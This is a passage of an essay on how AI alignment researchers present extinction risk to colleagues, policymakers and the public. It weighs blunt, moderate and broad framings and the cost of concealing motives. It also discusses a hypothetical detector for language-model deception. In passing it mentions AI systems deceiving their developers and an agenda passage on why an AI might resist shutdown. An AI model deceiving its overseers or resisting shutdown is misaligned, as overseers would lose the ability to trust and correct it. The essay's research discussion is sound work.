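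Bluntness may also put off undecided researchers. Soares advises people to speak as if the danger were an "obvious serious threat", but the typical researcher in AI Impacts' surveys gave an extremely bad outcome a 5% chance, and may think a colleague who finds extinction obvious has poor judgement. Soares says he means courage about content, not tone, and he accepts that arrogance and overconfidence can cause a backlash. On that reading, someone can follow his advice by saying "I think this could kill everyone, and here is where my argument might fail".

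Risk estimates raise a separate difficulty because the same figure means different things to different people. Axios explains that inside an AI company, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology. Outsiders hear a risk they would never accept from a plane or a drug. Explaining how uncertain the number is would help both researchers and politicians, while rounding it down for researchers and up for politicians would be dishonest.

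Stated most plainly, the extreme view can even discourage people from doing alignment research. Krueger told the committee that interpretability, testing and alignment were all technically inadequate for superintelligent AI, and that no amount of investment should be expected to change this in the foreseeable future. That pessimism supports his request that politicians slow or pause AI development, but a doctoral student who believed him might reasonably become a campaigner instead of an alignment researcher. Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, makes a claim that is nearly as alarming but leaves more for researchers to do. Axios quotes him as expecting humanity to lose control permanently if it builds superintelligence "without more robust alignment".

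### Being a distinct moderate

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argues for moderate work in *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, mainly because he thinks having to persuade well-informed AI company staff improves the moderate's reasoning. He thinks campaigners mostly address people who know little about AI and whose attention they have to grab, so they feel less pressure to get details right. He can also see whether a company does what he asked, and doesn't need to defend allies he disagrees with.

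If he is right, moderate work should earn credibility with experts as a by-product, because it forces people to make arguments that experts can't easily refute. But his evidence is his own experience, and AI company staff have more use for cheap safeguards than most professors do. He is also enthusiastic about many radical projects, and he concedes that moderates can become too friendly with AI companies and that these advantages don't show that moderates have the right strategy.

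Yudkowsky objected in the comments that people who want to seem moderate end up believing whatever sounds reasonable. He cited a forecast, popular among moderates in 2021, whose median date for AGI was around 2050, which he considers absurd in hindsight. Others replied that Shlegeris was recommending moderate strategies rather than moderate beliefs, and that hindsight makes hard questions look easy. Yudkowsky's point is still a useful warning about credibility, because forecasters can earn a reputation for good sense by agreeing with their audience, but will have no better record than anyone else if events prove that audience wrong.

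Trevor Levin, who has written about AI policy, worries that a radical proposal may make its moderate allies look unreasonable, especially to busy policymakers who judge ideas by who supports them. He thinks campaigners rely too much on the image of the Overton window, the range of policies considered acceptable, which makes it hard to imagine that pushing could narrow that range. Levin prefers small wins that make the next step easier. One of his examples was a US executive order that gave the government authority to collect information about the most advanced AI models. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so small wins can be reversed too.

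Levin welcomed the 2023 statement on extinction, but thought Yudkowsky's article in Time had probably done harm. He had heard people mention bombing data centres to make a milder idea seem sensible, but often they did it to show that "doomers" were not worth listening to.

He acknowledged that he knew of little systematic evidence. One critic had asked between 20 and 40 policymakers what annoyed them in meetings. They complained about visitors who were ill-informed, rude or vague about what they wanted, but none complained that visitors' ideas were too radical. This is weak evidence, because few people would tell a visitor that radical ideas put them off. However, the experiments on the public also found that a radical agenda made almost no difference to a separate moderate group. Another critic argued that Congress now passes few, mostly large bills, which favours bigger requests. Even if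 so, this has no bearing on how researchers react.

Simon Lermen's *Radical Flank Effect and Reasonable Moderate Effect* raises the reverse worry, that moderates can discredit radicals who are right. Lermen imagines three people exploring a cave as stones begin to fall. One wants to go deeper for treasure, another wants to leave at once, and the third suggests going on with helmets, which makes leaving look extreme. When a large rock comes down, the group finally agrees to wear helmets, when it might have turned back instead.

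The story assumes that the cave is about to collapse, but people disagree about whether AI poses such an imminent danger. The effect it describes is still plausible. In Dasch and colleagues' experiments, a violent group lost support when it appeared beside a peaceful one in the fracking study, but hardly any in the catering study. Those groups differed in tactics, while Lermen is concerned with aims, so the size of any effect on calls for a halt to AI is unknown.

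Whether Lermen's effect is harmful depends on which policy is right. If moderate work makes a halt look extreme, an alignment researcher who opposes a halt loses nothing. But a researcher who privately favours a halt could become more acceptable to colleagues by doing moderate work while making the policy they want less likely.

### Widening the field

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh want researchers to see AI safety as a continuation of the safety engineering that made aircraft and medicines reliable long before people worried about superintelligence. They also think that defining AI safety by extinction risk misleads the public about what safety researchers do. Keeping a classifier accurate when its data are noisy closely resembles making a machine reliable, and defending a model against malicious inputs closely resembles cybersecurity. Researchers can contribute to either even if they reject all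 predictions of AI catastrophe.

In their later paper, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh propose that AI safety and AI ethics researchers work on shared problems without agreeing on philosophy. Both groups want AI systems that outsiders can inspect, results that others can reproduce, and better oversight by governments. The paper suggests joint attempts to make AI systems misbehave, and workshops where opponents argue with each other directly. Nicholas Carlini, a co-author of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, makes a similar appeal in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*. He puts the risk of extinction on the same spectrum as AI's less extreme harms. He asks people who fear doom to discuss the risks that others are willing to hear about, and asks everyone else to see doom as their own worry taken one step further.

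The surveys suggest that this approach has a large potential audience, because most researchers support safety research while few name extinction as their main worry. But broad support may not produce new recruits, and mentioning bias as a safety topic didn't raise support in AI Impacts' survey. PauseAI once shared its material in a Facebook group of about 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI and got no response. Artists are very different from machine learning researchers, but the episode shows that a shared opponent isn't always enough to get people to engage.

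Researchers in a wider field can also neglect the problem that its founders cared about. Ngo complains that "alignment" already covers work on stopping chatbots from saying offensive things, and that "AI safety" now mainly describes a social circle. If the label covers nearly everything, a university could expand its safety research tenfold without anyone studying whether an AI might deceive its developers. Funders can guard against this by naming the specific problem they want solved, which would also spare researchers an argument about what the label means.

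Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh themselves warn against shallow cooperation, in which one group may borrow the other's concerns as cover without changing its work. They also see calls to "focus on the technical work" as a way to avoid disagreements about values. This criticism applies to the plan to win people over through benchmarks and ordinary vocabulary. It has some merit when researchers are deciding which risks deserve funding, but much less when they are checking whether a method detects false answers, because people with opposite values can run the same test.

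### Dissociation and concealment

Any of the four proposals can tempt people to hide what they think. A researcher who fears extinction can honestly condemn a firebombing, reject another group's demands or say that a forecast is badly argued. A paper can also leave out its author's deeper reasons for writing it, since readers rarely expect them. But researchers conceal their views when they mislead others, for example by telling a colleague who asks about their motives that they care only about better products.

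Attentive readers may notice even a change of emphasis. In the email in *Diary of a Doomer* (2026), Krueger accused the Future of Life Institute of softening its research agenda to win support. Krueger also pointed out that the agenda contained darker passages than a magazine article about it had suggested, including one on why an AI might resist being switched off. The article's author had admitted underplaying the institute's interest in acting on superintelligence. Krueger shared the institute's worries, and an unsympathetic reader might have judged the institute more harshly.

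People can quickly lose trust in someone whose plans seem to contradict their arguments. Ngo recalls Sam Altman arguing that faster progress towards AGI would be safer, because it would leave less spare computing power for a sudden leap later. Ngo took this at face value, then heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would create more computing power. Altman may have had other reasons or changed his mind, but Ngo no longer believed that the argument had been sincere.

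A rough calculation shows when concealment would pay even for someone who didn't mind being dishonest. Suppose that 50 of a researcher's 100 colleagues would read a paper that openly mentions extinction, and 60 would read it if the researcher hid that concern. If colleagues found out, only 20 would still be willing to read it. Concealment gains 10 readers and risks 40, so it pays only if the chance of discovery is below

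*10 ÷ 40 = 25%.*

These numbers are invented, but the problem grows with every paper. If each of five papers carries a separate 10% chance of exposure, the chance that at least one gives the researcher away is

*1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.*

If a single exposure made the researcher lose 40 readers on each of the five papers, the expected loss would be about 16 readers per paper, more than the 10 gained. Other alignment researchers might suffer too, as researchers on the same topic did when someone else's fraud came to light. Hiding a motive is much less serious than faking data, but colleagues who caught one alignment researcher doing it could easily start to wonder whether others do it too.

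Hendrycks avoided most of this risk by publishing his concern about extinction under his own name, soon after an academic paper that said little about it. Nobody can expose a concern he has already published, though some readers may dislike the difference between the two publications.

### One paper, four introductions

Imagine a professor who has built a detector for deception in language models. It reads a model's internal activity and flags answers that the model has the information to know are false. The professor did the work out of fear that a future AI could deceive its developers and end up killing everyone. The results, however, concern today's models and would be just as true if that fear were baseless. Each of the four proposals suggests a different opening sentence:

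| Proposal | Opening sentence |
|---|---|
| Machine learning's standards | "Language models sometimes give false answers when they have the information to give true ones." |
| The extreme view | "An AI system that deceived its developers could cause human extinction." |
| The distinct moderate | "AI companies could test their models for deception before release at little cost." |
| The wider field | "False answers from AI systems already mislead patients and customers." |

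The opening that follows machine learning's standards probably has the best chance with reviewers. The rest of the paper would report how often the detector works on models that weren't used to build it, compare it with simpler methods and release the code. But a reviewer could fairly ask why anyone needs to read a model's internal activity when they could check its answers against an encyclopedia. The professor's real reason is that future systems may know things people can't check, and leaving that out would make the paper weaker and less candid.

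With the extreme opening, the professor gives the reason but asks reviewers to accept a disputed claim before they have seen any results. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* is also upfront about existential risk, but its preface explains that the main goal is not to argue that such a catastrophe is likely. It addresses researchers who already have some interest in the subject. The professor could likewise mention the fear in a sentence or two and state that the results don't depend on it. Students who share the fear could then find the paper, which they might miss if it never mentioned the subject.

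The moderate opening suits a paper written for AI companies, provided the test really is cheap. It would mislead readers if the professor thought companies should stop building such systems altogether and let readers assume otherwise. Lermen's worry applies here, because a company might cite the detector as proof that no halt is needed. The professor could reduce that risk by reporting how often the detector fails and stating that passing the test doesn't make a model safe.

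The opening about patients and customers is honest only if the research covers them. A detector trained on deliberate lies might miss ordinary mistakes, which probably cause most of the harm from false answers today. The professor could invite a researcher who studies medical chatbots to join the project and test the detector on real medical questions. If the medical example appeared only in the introduction, it would be the kind of borrowing that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn about.

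The professor could combine most of these. He or she could open the paper with the technical problem, report tests on medical questions, and explain in one sentence that the method may matter most for future systems that people can't check, including some that could threaten human survival. Nobody has measured how many readers that sentence would put off. If a parliamentary committee later asked why the work mattered, the professor could talk about extinction at length without contradicting the paper.

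But the decision may not be the professor's alone. If a doctoral student did most of the experiments, the student will probably be first author and has more to lose if the topic puts people off. The professor should ask the student before mentioning extinction in the introduction, and could instead explain the concern in a talk or essay under the professor's name only.
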